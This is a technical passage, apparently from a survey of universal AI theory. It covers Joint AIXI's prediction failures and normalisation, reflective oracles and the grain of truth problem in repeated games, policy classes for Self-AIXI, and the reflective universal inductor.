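Dividing the probability of a history by the probability of the same history without its last percept gives a prediction of that percept:

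$$M(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \frac{M(h_{<t} a_t e_t)}{M(h_{<t} a_t)} = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h_{<t} a_t)\, \lambda(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

Just as AIXI does with $\xi$, Joint AIXI plans using these probabilities and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. $M$ also predicts the agent's future actions, but the planning rule doesn't use those predictions.

The two agents differ in the weights. AIXI uses $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$, which the latest action does not affect. In Joint AIXI, the action counts as data:

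$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t} a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\, \frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{M(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

Suppose again that a lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.3 in another, and that both worlds are equally likely. AIXI expects a reward with probability 0.6 if it pulls the lever. Now suppose the agent pulls the lever with probability 0.8 in the first world and 0.2 in the second. For Joint AIXI, a pull raises the weight of the first world from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of a reward becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choice as evidence about the world, which makes it a kind of evidential decision-maker.

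This effect disappears if the prior treats policy and environment as independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the action's contribution to the weights then cancels out of the percept predictions, and that the single mixture splits into two like those of Self-AIXI.

### Good predictions of histories and poor predictions of percepts

One distribution dominates another if it assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns. $M$ dominates the joint distribution formed by Self-AIXI's two mixtures because that distribution is a lower semicomputable universe. This might seem to imply that $M$ also predicts percepts at least as well as AIXI's mixture, up to a constant.

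Domination does not guarantee that $M$ predicts percepts well, because the probability of a history is the product of an action part and a percept part, and domination puts a lower bound only on the product. If $M$ predicts the actions increasingly better than any particular computable policy does, its percept predictions can keep getting worse without violating that bound.

Wyeth and Hutter show that this can happen in a very simple environment. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, makes no observations, and receives a reward equal to its action. If the actions are 0, 1, 1, 0, the history is 00 11 11 00. AIXI's mixture contains this copying rule with some positive weight $w$. Since the rule predicts every percept with certainty, the mixture gives the percepts a total probability of at least $w$, whatever the actions are.

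$M$ has no such guarantee. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which a computable rule fixes some of the bits and the others are arbitrary, as in classification, where the labels may follow a simple rule even if the images don't. They proved that there is an infinite sequence of doubled bits on which the probability $M$ gives to the second copy does not converge to one. If the first copies are actions and the second copies are percepts, $M$'s probability for the correct percept falls short of one by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. If that probability is 0.9 on 50 such occasions, the total probability of the percepts drops to about 0.005, and it keeps falling towards zero. The probability that AIXI's mixture gives to these percepts never falls below $w$, so the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter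 conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint one either.

### Where the missing probability goes

Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that $M$ gives to the next bit being 0 and being 1 add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the sequence has ended. This remainder shrinks to zero on a computable sequence, but Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence on which it keeps returning to nearly one.

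Given a threshold of $2^{-n}$, the construction starts with the empty string and runs a program that approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation shows that one of the string's two one-bit extensions has probability above the threshold, the construction appends the other bit. Each step excludes more than $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so there are at most $2^n$ steps. The process stops at a string $z$ whose one-bit extensions each have probability at most $2^{-n}$.

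But $z$ itself is fairly probable, because a short program produces it. The program needs only the number $n$, which takes about $2 \log_2 n$ bits to write down, so $M(z)$ is at least a constant times $1/n^2$. After printing $z$, the program waits forever for another extension to cross the threshold. The probability that anything follows $z$ is therefore at most a constant times $n^2 2^{1-n}$, which is about 0.0008 for $n = 20$, ignoring the constant.

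Joining many such strings, with $n$ growing fast enough to outweigh everything before it, gives an infinite sequence on which $M$ repeatedly assigns probability close to 1 to the sequence ending. The counterexample is this sequence with every bit doubled. A program that prints the original sequence up to some bit and stops can be changed, with a fixed number of extra bits, to print the doubled sequence and stop just before that bit's second copy. So at infinitely many points where a second copy is due, $M$ assigns at least a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending there.

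$M$ therefore assigns too little probability to the correct percept without assigning high probability to a wrong one. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, so a forecaster who names the likelier bit would eventually be right every time. A planner also needs accurate probabilities, because it multiplies them by rewards. Suppose that action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 and action 1 gives a reward of 1, and that a history that ends earns nothing more. If $M$ gives the true percept a probability of 0.9 after action 0 but only 0.4 after action 1, the expected rewards are 0.45 and 0.4, and the agent takes the worse action.

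The failure does not depend on the choice of universal machine, or on whether the predictor is defined by random programs or as a weighted mixture, because Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two definitions give exactly the same class of predictors. They also showed that every predictor in this class loses some probability at every step. The minimum loss is harmless because its total over an infinite sequence is finite, and only specially constructed sequences cause the large losses.

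A wider class contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, think that some members of this class avoid the failure. If so, the negative result applies to a particular way of building a universal predictor and does not follow from universality alone.

### Normalisation

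Solomonoff himself preferred a version of $M$ that removes the missing probability. It divides the probability of each possible next symbol by their sum:

$$\hat{M}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{M(x_{<t}\, x_t)}{\sum_{x'} M(x_{<t}\, x')}$$

Most researchers had dropped this step for convenience because it seldom makes a difference, but it does here. Lattimore and colleagues consider any computable rule that predicts the next bit at some positions and abstains at the others. If the rule predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, the probability that $\hat{M}$ assigns to the correct bit at those positions converges to one, whatever the remaining bits are.

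The proof concerns programs that print the actual sequence so far and then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, a machine can check each program's output and cut it off at the first violation. Each such program then describes one finite string, and the description must encode where the violation occurs. Along any infinite sequence, the total weight of these self-contained descriptions becomes negligible compared with the weight of all programs that print the same string and may continue. The weight on wrong bits therefore becomes negligible relative to the weight on correct ones. Programs that stop printing may still hold a large share of the weight, but normalisation removes them from the comparison.

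Wyeth and Hutter obtain their positive result as a corollary. In a deterministic environment, one percept has probability one after each action, and a program that approximates the probabilities from below can identify it by waiting until some percept exceeds one half. The environment is then a computable rule for the percepts, so

$$\hat{M}(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) \to 1$$

for every deterministic, lower semicomputable environment and every infinite sequence of actions. Normalisation costs little in computability, since a program can only approximate the conditional probabilities in the limit with or without it.

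### How fast the normalised predictor learns

The 2011 theorem gave no rate of convergence and relied on a lemma that its discoverers had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who could find no public proof of that lemma, published a self-contained proof in October 2026, together with the first rates. For a rule with a program of $k$ bits, the sum of the squared probabilities that $\hat{M}$ gives to the wrong bits is at most a constant times $k^4\, 2^{2k}$, so these probabilities go to zero.

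Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for something stronger, a bound on the plain sum of the errors that is proportional to the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound exists. For some computable rules, there are sequences of length $N$ on which the errors add up to at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log N}{(\log \log N)^2}$$

This holds for the copying rule, and even for an environment that always returns the same percept. AIXI's kind of mixture does better, since its total error stays below $k \ln 2$ plus a constant whatever the actions are. For a 20-bit rule, $k \ln 2$ is about 14. So normalisation lets the joint predictor learn the copying rule, but it still does worse than AIXI's kind of mixture because it treats the actions as something to predict.

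The expression above grows very slowly with $N$. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is only about 1.8 at $N = 2^{64}$. The dependence on $k$ is a larger concern, since $2^{2k}$ is about a trillion for a 20-bit rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether this exponential growth is necessary in general. For rules that depend only on the latest input and run within a fixed time limit, they prove a bound on the squared errors that grows only slightly faster than $k^3$. For an agent, such rules describe environments whose percept depends only on the latest action.

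### The agent's own actions

An adversary picks the actions in the negative theorem, whereas joint AIXI picks them to earn reward, and nobody has shown that it would produce a sequence on which $M$ fails. In the copying environment, for example, an agent that does well always plays 1. Its history is then all 1s, a computable sequence that $M$ learns to predict even without normalisation. The sequences on which $M$ fails are incomputable, so they must contain infinitely many 0s, each of which earns no reward.

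If a computable policy generates the actions and a computable environment generates the percepts, the two together form a universe in Joint AIXI's class. $M$ then has a grain of truth, and its predictions converge even when the policy and environment are both random. This guarantee does not cover Joint AIXI itself, because its policy is not computable. Meulemans and colleagues add that the policy is probably not lower semicomputable either, in which case the history it produces may lie outside Joint AIXI's own hypotheses. The usual proof of success therefore does not apply, and Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether Joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

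Random environments are the main open case for arbitrary actions. Lattimore and colleagues asked in 2011 whether $\hat{M}$ also learns a rule that fixes only the probabilities of the selected bits, and thought a proof would need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter consider a positive answer unlikely. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems on selected bits cover only deterministic rules, so they do not answer this question. Even in deterministic environments, the positive theorem covers only percepts that follow the actions actually taken, and AIXI's own convergence guarantee has the same limit.

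### Keeping a rule for percepts alone

The copying rule is what learning theorists call a sleeping expert, a predictor that makes predictions only at certain times. It predicts percepts but not actions. AIXI's class can include such a rule because its hypotheses take the actions as input. Every hypothesis in $M$ is instead a distribution over complete sequences, so $M$ can include the copying rule only in combination with a policy that predicts the actions. On the adversary's sequence, no computable policy predicts the actions as well as $M$ itself does. Chiang and Wyeth argue in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior* that the ordinary Solomonoff prior can use sleeping experts only in a weak sense, but they have not proved that it can't use them in the stronger sense.

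Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that avoids the problem. It first turns each universe into an environment, by keeping only the universe's predictions of percepts given actions, and averages afterwards:

$$\xi'(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \lambda(e_i \mid h_{<i} a_i)$$

In $\xi'$, the actions no longer affect the weights of the universes. $\xi'$ dominates both $M$ and AIXI's mixture because its sum includes the percept predictions of each. Those of $M$ are included because $M$ is itself a lower semicomputable universe. AIXI's mixture becomes such a universe when any lower semicomputable policy supplies the actions, and its percept predictions stay the same. $\xi'$ therefore keeps at least a fixed weight on the copying rule whatever the agent does. It can still learn from actions to some extent, because actions count as evidence in the term for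 $M$, but that term gains weight only by predicting percepts well.

Wyeth and Hutter mention this mixture only in passing and do not study an agent that plans with it. The formula also needs a convention for universes that assign probability zero to an action, because their predictions after that action are undefined. A reflective oracle removes the conflict in a different way. Wyeth shows that, with such an oracle, the joint mixture and the product of two separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor.

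## Reflective oracles and a hypothesis class that contains the agent

The guarantees for Self-AIXI and Joint AIXI require an agent's hypotheses to cover its own behaviour, and neither construction ensures that they do. Game theorists had met the same obstacle. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn by Bayes' rule in an endlessly repeated game eventually play close to an equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that can meet this condition. If the players believe that their opponents' policies come from the class, their own best policies must belong to it too.

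### Why the class must be a fixed point

Two trivial hypothesis classes do not work. A class with a single policy for each player, chosen so that each is a best reply to the others, leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive weight.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of policies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best reply to any mixture of its members. In each round, two players cooperate or defect. Each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. All but one of the policies cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The remaining policy has no fixed step and defects only after the opponent does.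 Against any mixture of these policies, a player who has seen a defection expects the opponent to keep defecting and should defect too. Before that, the player only has to choose when, if ever, to start defecting, and each choice corresponds to a policy in the class.

The class can be enlarged with Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. After both players defect, an opponent playing Tit for Tat would cooperate again if the player cooperated first. A patient player who thinks such an opponent is likely enough does best to cooperate for a step or two, then go back to defecting if the opponent doesn't respond. No policy in the enlarged class behaves this way, and adding one that does would start the loop that makes problem 2 hard to repair.

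The regress is even more direct when both players are programs that can read each other's source code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the example of matching pennies. Each player picks heads or tails, and the first player wins if the picks match, while the second wins if they differ. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. No other method could give both programs perfect predictions either. If the first program picks heads, the second predicts this and picks tails, but then the first would have predicted that and picked tails too. A device that reports which ordinary programs halt would not help, because it could not answer questions about programs that use the device.

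### What a reflective oracle answers

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, and the question is whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$.

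Let $P_T(1 \mid x)$ and $P_T(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ halts with output 1 or 0, when it can flip coins and call the oracle. They may add up to less than one, because $T$ may run forever. The oracle is reflective if every program and input have a cutoff $c$ with

$$P_T(1 \mid x) \;\le\; c \;\le\; 1 - P_T(0 \mid x)$$

such that the oracle always answers "yes" when $p < c$ and "no" when $p > c$. When $p$ equals $c$ exactly, it may answer at random, with fresh randomness on each call.

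If $T$ always halts with an output of 0 or 1, the cutoff is the probability that it outputs 1. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the cutoff may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7.

The standard test is a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A program can obtain its own source code by a standard construction, so it can make this query. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability $y$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. If $1-y$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, and the program would never output 1. If $1-y$ were below one half, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is $y = 1/2$. The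 program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the only probability at which the oracle may answer at random.

Changing the threshold does not help the program contradict the oracle. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle has to answer "yes" 30% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

The same reasoning applies to matching pennies. Each program queries the oracle about whether the other picks heads with probability above one half, then plays its best reply. If the second program were more likely to pick heads, the first, which wins by matching, would always pick heads, and the second would then always pick tails, a contradiction. The same contradiction arises with heads and tails swapped, so both programs must pick heads with probability one half. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program flips a coin.

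### Why such an oracle exists

A graph shows why the oracle has a consistent answer for the program that does the opposite of what it predicts. As the oracle's probability of answering "yes" rises from zero to one, the program's probability of outputting 1 falls in a straight line from one to zero. The oracle's rule is a step, because it must answer "no" when the program's probability of outputting 1 is below one half and "yes" when it is above. If the oracle also had to give a definite answer at exactly one half, the step would have a gap and the line would pass through it, so no answer would be consistent. Because the oracle may randomise there, a vertical segment fills the gap, and the line crosses it where both probabilities are one half.

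Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general case with two infinite tables. One lists the oracle's probability of answering "yes" to each query, and the other lists each program's probability of outputting 1 from each state of its computation. The tables constrain each other. A query's entry must be 1 if its program's entry is above the query's threshold and 0 if it is below, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A program's entry must equal its entry one step later, or the average over the possible results if that step is a coin flip or an oracle call.

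The proof takes any pair of tables and considers every revised pair that obeys these rules, using values from the original pair. The freedom at the threshold ensures that any average of two allowed revisions is also allowed, and that allowed revisions remain allowed in the limit as the tables change. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some pair is an allowed revision of itself, and the first table in that pair is a reflective oracle.

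Leike and colleagues describe a search that approximates an oracle, which this proof does not construct. The search lists all queries and builds trial oracles. A trial oracle of level $k$ answers only the first $k$ queries, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. At level 10, for example, each of the ten queries has 1,025 possible probabilities. To test a trial oracle, the search runs the programs in those queries for at most $k$ steps. If a program makes one of the first $k$ queries, it receives "yes" or "no" with the trial oracle's probabilities, each lowered by $2^{-k-1}$ to allow for rounding, and it stops without output with the small remaining probability. It also stops if it makes any later query. The resulting output probabilities are lower bounds on the true ones, and the search rejects a trial oracle whose answers contradict them. Otherwise it refines the trial oracle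 to the next level, and it backtracks if no refinement passes.

The search never runs out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives a trial oracle that passes at every level. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the search can return to it only finitely many times, and its answers there eventually stop changing. In the limit, these answers form a reflective oracle. This oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can make guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, but there is no way to tell from the guesses how close they are.

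A program can approximate a reflective oracle, even though the oracle answers questions about all other programs, because those answers give limited information. If a program never halts, the oracle assigns it an output without indicating that it has done so. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can use any given reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. If one could, it could also compute the answers of the limit-computable oracle. Another program could then work out that oracle's answer about its own output without calling the oracle, and do the opposite with certainty, which is a contradiction that random answers would no longer prevent.

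### From one-shot games to a class of policies

The 2015 paper covers one-shot games. Its agents see the other players as an ordinary part of the world, which is itself a program with access to the oracle. In the same year, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor extended the idea to Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and in 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied it to the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, returned to the problem almost a decade later. In a LessWrong note, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, Wyeth describes the result as effectively the journal version of the 2016 paper.

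The newer paper also corrects the 2016 paper. Wyeth and colleagues write that the earlier paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Kalai and Lehrer consider Bayesian players in a known repeated game, whereas the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, which its agents explore by Thompson sampling. It suggested that reflective oracles also meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, but it gave no proof and did not explicitly construct the class of policies that a proof needs. It also stated that all players must know that the others are Bayesian, although they do not need to.

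Another change concerns the symbols that programs output. The 2016 paper used only 0 and 1, so any other set of actions had to be coded in bits. With two symbols, a single cutoff $c$ gives a complete prediction, $c$ for one symbol and $1-c$ for the other. With three or more actions, each needs its own cutoff $c_a$, and the cutoffs have to add up to one:

$$P_T(a \mid x) \le c_a, \qquad \sum_a c_a = 1$$

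The 2016 definition also let the oracle answer at random throughout the gap left by non-halting programs, so the oracle may have no single cutoff. Wyeth and colleagues use the stricter definition, with one cutoff per symbol, and extend both the fixed-point proof and the search to any finite set of symbols.

They also give the symbols types, such as actions and percepts, and require the cutoffs to add up to one within each type. The oracle can then complete both policies and environments, and it treats an output of the wrong type as a failure to halt. Separate oracles for actions and percepts would not work, because each would have to answer questions about the other.

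### The policies in the class

A program with the oracle can find any cutoff by repeated halving. It queries a threshold of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries determine the cutoff to within about a millionth. If a threshold equals the cutoff, the answer may be random, but the cutoff is an endpoint of both halves, so it stays in the remaining interval either way.

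The cutoffs turn every program, even one that sometimes runs forever, into a complete policy. The class consists of these policies for all programs with access to the oracle. It contains every computable policy, and simply listing the programs enumerates it.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why it is unusual for a universal predictor to be no harder to compute than its hypotheses. No program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, so Solomonoff's mixture uses the larger class of lower semicomputable semimeasures, and its predictions are therefore harder to compute than those of a computable hypothesis. Adding an ordinary, deterministic oracle doesn't solve the problem, because a universal predictor for the enlarged class needs a stronger oracle. A reflective oracle lets the predictor stay at the same level of computability as its hypotheses.

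The class also has to contain optimal policies. If a program with access to the oracle can compute an environment, another such program can compute the value of each action to any desired precision, because discounting limits how much the distant future matters. But if two actions have exactly the same value, no finite precision can show that they are equal, so a program that waits to find a difference before choosing will never choose.

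The oracle resolves such ties. For two actions with values $V_1$ and $V_2$ between 0 and 1, build a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + V_1 - V_2)$$

and ask the oracle whether this probability is above one half. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. With more actions, the agent compares each new action with the best one so far. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every environment whose probabilities are computable with the oracle has an optimal policy in the class. That policy may be random, since the agent leaves ties to the oracle. A deterministic optimal policy also exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it is typically not computable with the oracle.

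### A mixture inside its own class

A Bayesian player also needs a mixture $\zeta$ of the policies in the class, and $\zeta$ must belong to the class so that the player can compute a best reply to it. Keeping $\zeta$ in the class is straightforward if the prior weights $\omega(\pi)$ add up to one and a program can approximate them to any chosen precision. But Solomonoff's weights add up to less than one, and a program can only approximate them from below.

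The difficulty is predicting the next action, which requires dividing the mixture's probability for the longer history by its probability for the shorter one. A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but these approximations give no lower bound on the ratio, because the ratio falls as the estimate of the denominator rises.

Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program $Z$ that uses its own completed policy as the denominator. Call that completed policy $\zeta$, and let $\pi(h_{<t})$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gave to the actions in the history. The program outputs the next action $a$ with probability

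$$Z(a \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi)\, \frac{\pi(h_{<t})}{\zeta(h_{<t})}\, \pi(a \mid h_{<t})$$

The definition refers to itself but does not cause an infinite loop, because the program finds $\zeta(h_{<t})$ by querying the oracle about its own source code instead of running itself. The oracle gives this denominator to any precision, so the program can approximate the whole expression from below, which is enough to sample actions with these probabilities.

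Completion can only add probability, so $\zeta(a \mid h_{<t})$ is at least $Z(a \mid h_{<t})$. Multiplying by $\zeta(h_{<t})$ cancels the denominator:

$$\zeta(h_{<t}a) \;\ge\; \zeta(h_{<t})\, Z(a \mid h_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi)\, \pi(h_{<t}a)$$

The policy $\zeta$ therefore gives every sequence of actions at least as much probability as the weighted sum does. It dominates every policy in the class and is itself in the class. When the weights add up to less than one, $\zeta$ may not be an exact Bayesian mixture, but convergence requires only domination.

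### Weak and strong grains of truth

A player in a known game can then model each opponent as $\zeta$. Wyeth and colleagues define a weak grain of truth property that covers this case. It requires two things, whatever policies the opponents choose from the class. The player's beliefs must assign positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment, and the class must contain at least one best policy for those beliefs. The first follows from the domination of $\zeta$, and the second from how the oracle resolves ties. This is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to apply, so Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone.

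The strong property requires a player's hypotheses to include its true environment, which contains the other players. The player then assigns every event at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. This matters when the game is unknown. Wyeth and colleagues let each player mix over all environments computable with the oracle, so a player need not know at first that other players exist.

For unknown games, they replace the best policy with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Occasionally acting on less likely hypotheses gives it experience that a Bayes-optimal agent might avoid. However, their proof that the class contains this policy requires that the prior weights add up to one and that a program with the oracle can compute them to any precision. With Solomonoff's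 weights, the agent might never succeed in drawing a hypothesis. Completing the weights one at a time might not help, because the results might not add up to one.

### How the construction escapes the impossibility theorems

Two older results had suggested that no rich class could contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, in games such as matching pennies, a class of policies cannot satisfy four conditions at once:

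- Learnability: the players learn to predict each other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as renaming the actions.
- Purity: every randomised policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which takes only actions that the randomised policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player has a nearly best reply within the class.

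Wyeth and colleagues prove that their class violates purity. All programs with access to the oracle can be put in a numbered list. A contrarian policy uses the oracle at step $t$ to predict what program $t$ would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class comes from some program on the list. If that is program 57, the contrarian policy is certain to act differently from it at step 57, so no deterministic policy in the class can match the contrarian policy at every step. The contrarian policy also has a number, and at that step it has to predict its own action. It must then act at random, like the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

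Dean Foster and Peyton Young published the other result in 2001. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each player's rewards. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected reward, which now has probability zero, so the players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, one could exploit the other's choices, so they fail either to learn or to act rationally.

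The reply to Foster and Young is narrower. The class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards. Wyeth and colleagues add that exact ties can occur in their setting because the players' mixtures include programs that sometimes fail to halt. The way the oracle completes those programs can shift the expected rewards enough to make them exactly equal. The reply removes the contradiction but does not show that players would learn to predict each other if rewards were drawn at random from a continuum.

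### A policy class for Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to its own policy class, but did not give a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues supply one. They use $\zeta$ as the self-model and a dominant mixture $\xi$ of environments that are computable with the same oracle. A program with the oracle can then compute the value of taking any action now and acting afterwards as the self-model predicts. Comparing these values through the oracle gives Self-AIXI's choice. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore the completed policy of some program, so it already has a positive weight in $\zeta$.

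They also prove a version in which only the policies, not the environments, use the oracle. This version requires a class of environments with a dominant member whose predictions a program can compute. The class of all environments with computable predictions does not qualify because no program can list it. Letting the environments use the same oracle as the policies avoids this problem.

This removes the circularity but not the need for the off-policy condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a version of Self-AIXI that takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. It proves, without the off-policy condition, that the agent's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the optimum. In the two-move game, an occasional random R would lead the agent to the second move, where its choice of R would correct the self-model. But the agent keeps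 making random moves even after it has learned everything it needs. If $\varepsilon$ is computable, the reflective class contains this agent too, because the class is closed under computable changes to its policies.

### Reflective AIXI and partial rules

Reflective AIXI plans like AIXI, but its hypotheses are the environments computable with a reflective oracle. Those environments can contain other reflective AIXIs, so this agent solves problem 2 for agents that share an oracle. It also partly solves problem 1, since the agent's own policy is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues accept the 2016 and 2025 results as solutions for dualistic agents and propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to the oracle for embedded agents.

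Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They argue that with a reflective oracle, the analysis no longer needs to treat the agent's own actions as if an adversary chose them, as it did for Joint AIXI. A program can also compute the probability of the next action or percept directly, so every universe in the class splits into a policy and an environment that are both computable with the oracle. They say the serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computation, and that it is unclear how it would treat its own repeated self-improvement.

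Kusum shows that a reflective predictor also learns the copying rule, on which Joint AIXI's unnormalised predictor can fail. The proof constructs a hypothesis that predicts percepts by the rule and borrows the predictor's own probabilities for the actions. Without the oracle, such a hypothesis might lie outside the class, because the predictor is harder to compute than its hypotheses. With the oracle it belongs to the class, so the predictor dominates it. The probabilities of the actions are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves a bound on the percepts alone. If the rule takes $k$ bits to describe, then for every sequence of actions

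$$-\sum_t \ln \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) \;\le\; k \ln 2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $\xi$ is the predictor of the whole sequence. The bound has the same form as the one for AIXI's kind of mixture, and it holds however irregular the actions are, even if an adversary chooses them. Kusum also extends the result to rules that give only probabilities, the case still open for Solomonoff's normalised predictor, and to rules that give only upper and lower limits on those probabilities.

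### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that every agent consults the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give incompatible answers. Suppose two drivers each choose left or right and earn a reward only if they choose the same side. Each asks the oracle which side the other is more likely to take. Under one reflective oracle both drivers keep left, under another both keep right, and under a third both choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any one-shot game the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, and that for every such equilibrium some reflective oracle produces it. The choice of shared oracle therefore determines the equilibrium before the agents have learned anything about each other.

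If one driver used the oracle for left and the other used the oracle for right, each would be wrong about the other. Learning might not correct the mistake, because each driver's hypotheses are programs that call that driver's own oracle, and they may not include a policy computed with a different one. In that case, the driver's hypothesis class would no longer contain a grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people or machines in general. They consider it more sensible for a single agent that models both itself and its environment, since the agent can use one oracle for both. The true environment must belong to the hypothesis class but need not contain an oracle. They speculate that members of a common culture, or parts of one mind, might share something that works like an oracle.

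### Probabilities that the oracle makes up

The oracle also has to assign the probability that non-halting programs leave over, and the definition hardly restricts how it does so. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program never outputs anything, then for any probability distribution, some reflective oracle completes the program into that distribution. Any distribution, even one that no program could approximate, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle, so not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, although some are.

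This weakens the link between the prior and simplicity. In Solomonoff's prior, a short program has a high weight because it gives a short explanation of the data. In the reflective class, a 10-bit program that loops forever can have a weight of about one thousandth, even though the oracle fills in its predictions. A limit-computable oracle fixes these predictions, but in the known construction they depend on details such as the order in which the search lists its queries.

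Two agents with the same programs and prior weights can start with different beliefs if their oracles differ. The choice of oracle can worsen an agent's early predictions and its beliefs about actions it never tries, but it doesn't harm convergence, because a hypothesis that predicts badly loses weight whatever its origin. Every reflective oracle's hypothesis class contains all computable distributions. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distributions belong to all of these classes.

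## The reflective universal inductor

The reflective universal inductor (RUI) keeps these made-up probabilities out of an agent's beliefs. It is a universal predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can query the predictor itself. Meulemans and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as part of MUPI, their framework for embedded agents.

They wanted a class of universes that contains every computable universe and every universe in which agents who reason with this class act in a computable environment, with as few other incomputable universes as possible. The case of Joint AIXI suggests that Solomonoff's class of lower semicomputable universes is too small.

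### Machines that write universes

In this construction, each hypothesis is a machine that writes a universe as one long string of bits. A code translates the bits into alternating actions and percepts, starting with an action. With three actions, for example, the codes could be 0, 10 and 11, so that every infinite string can be decoded. The same machine therefore generates both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings.

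The machine can flip coins and call an oracle. For now, the oracle can be any rule $\tau$ that gives each query a probability of being answered "yes", and each call is sampled independently. Let $\lambda_M^{\tau}(h)$ be the probability that the output of machine $M$ begins with the history $h$. This distribution is the universe that $M$ describes, and it is a semimeasure because $M$ may stop producing output.

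Before each output bit, a machine must compute a number $N$ without calling the oracle, and it may then call the oracle at most $N$ times before writing the bit. The machine's code must make this structure explicit so that an ordinary program can check it and list all the valid machines. A machine that never uses the oracle sets $N$ to zero, so the class still contains every lower semicomputable universe.

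### An oracle for the mixture

The mixture over all these universes has the same form as Solomonoff's:

$$\rho_{\tau}(h) = \sum_{M} w(M)\, \lambda_M^{\tau}(h)$$

The standard version weights each machine by its code, as Solomonoff induction does. The mixture learns to predict every universe in its class, whatever the oracle is. If the oracle always answers "no", the result is ordinary Solomonoff induction. The class then leaves out agents that plan with the mixture, because its machines cannot access the mixture's predictions.

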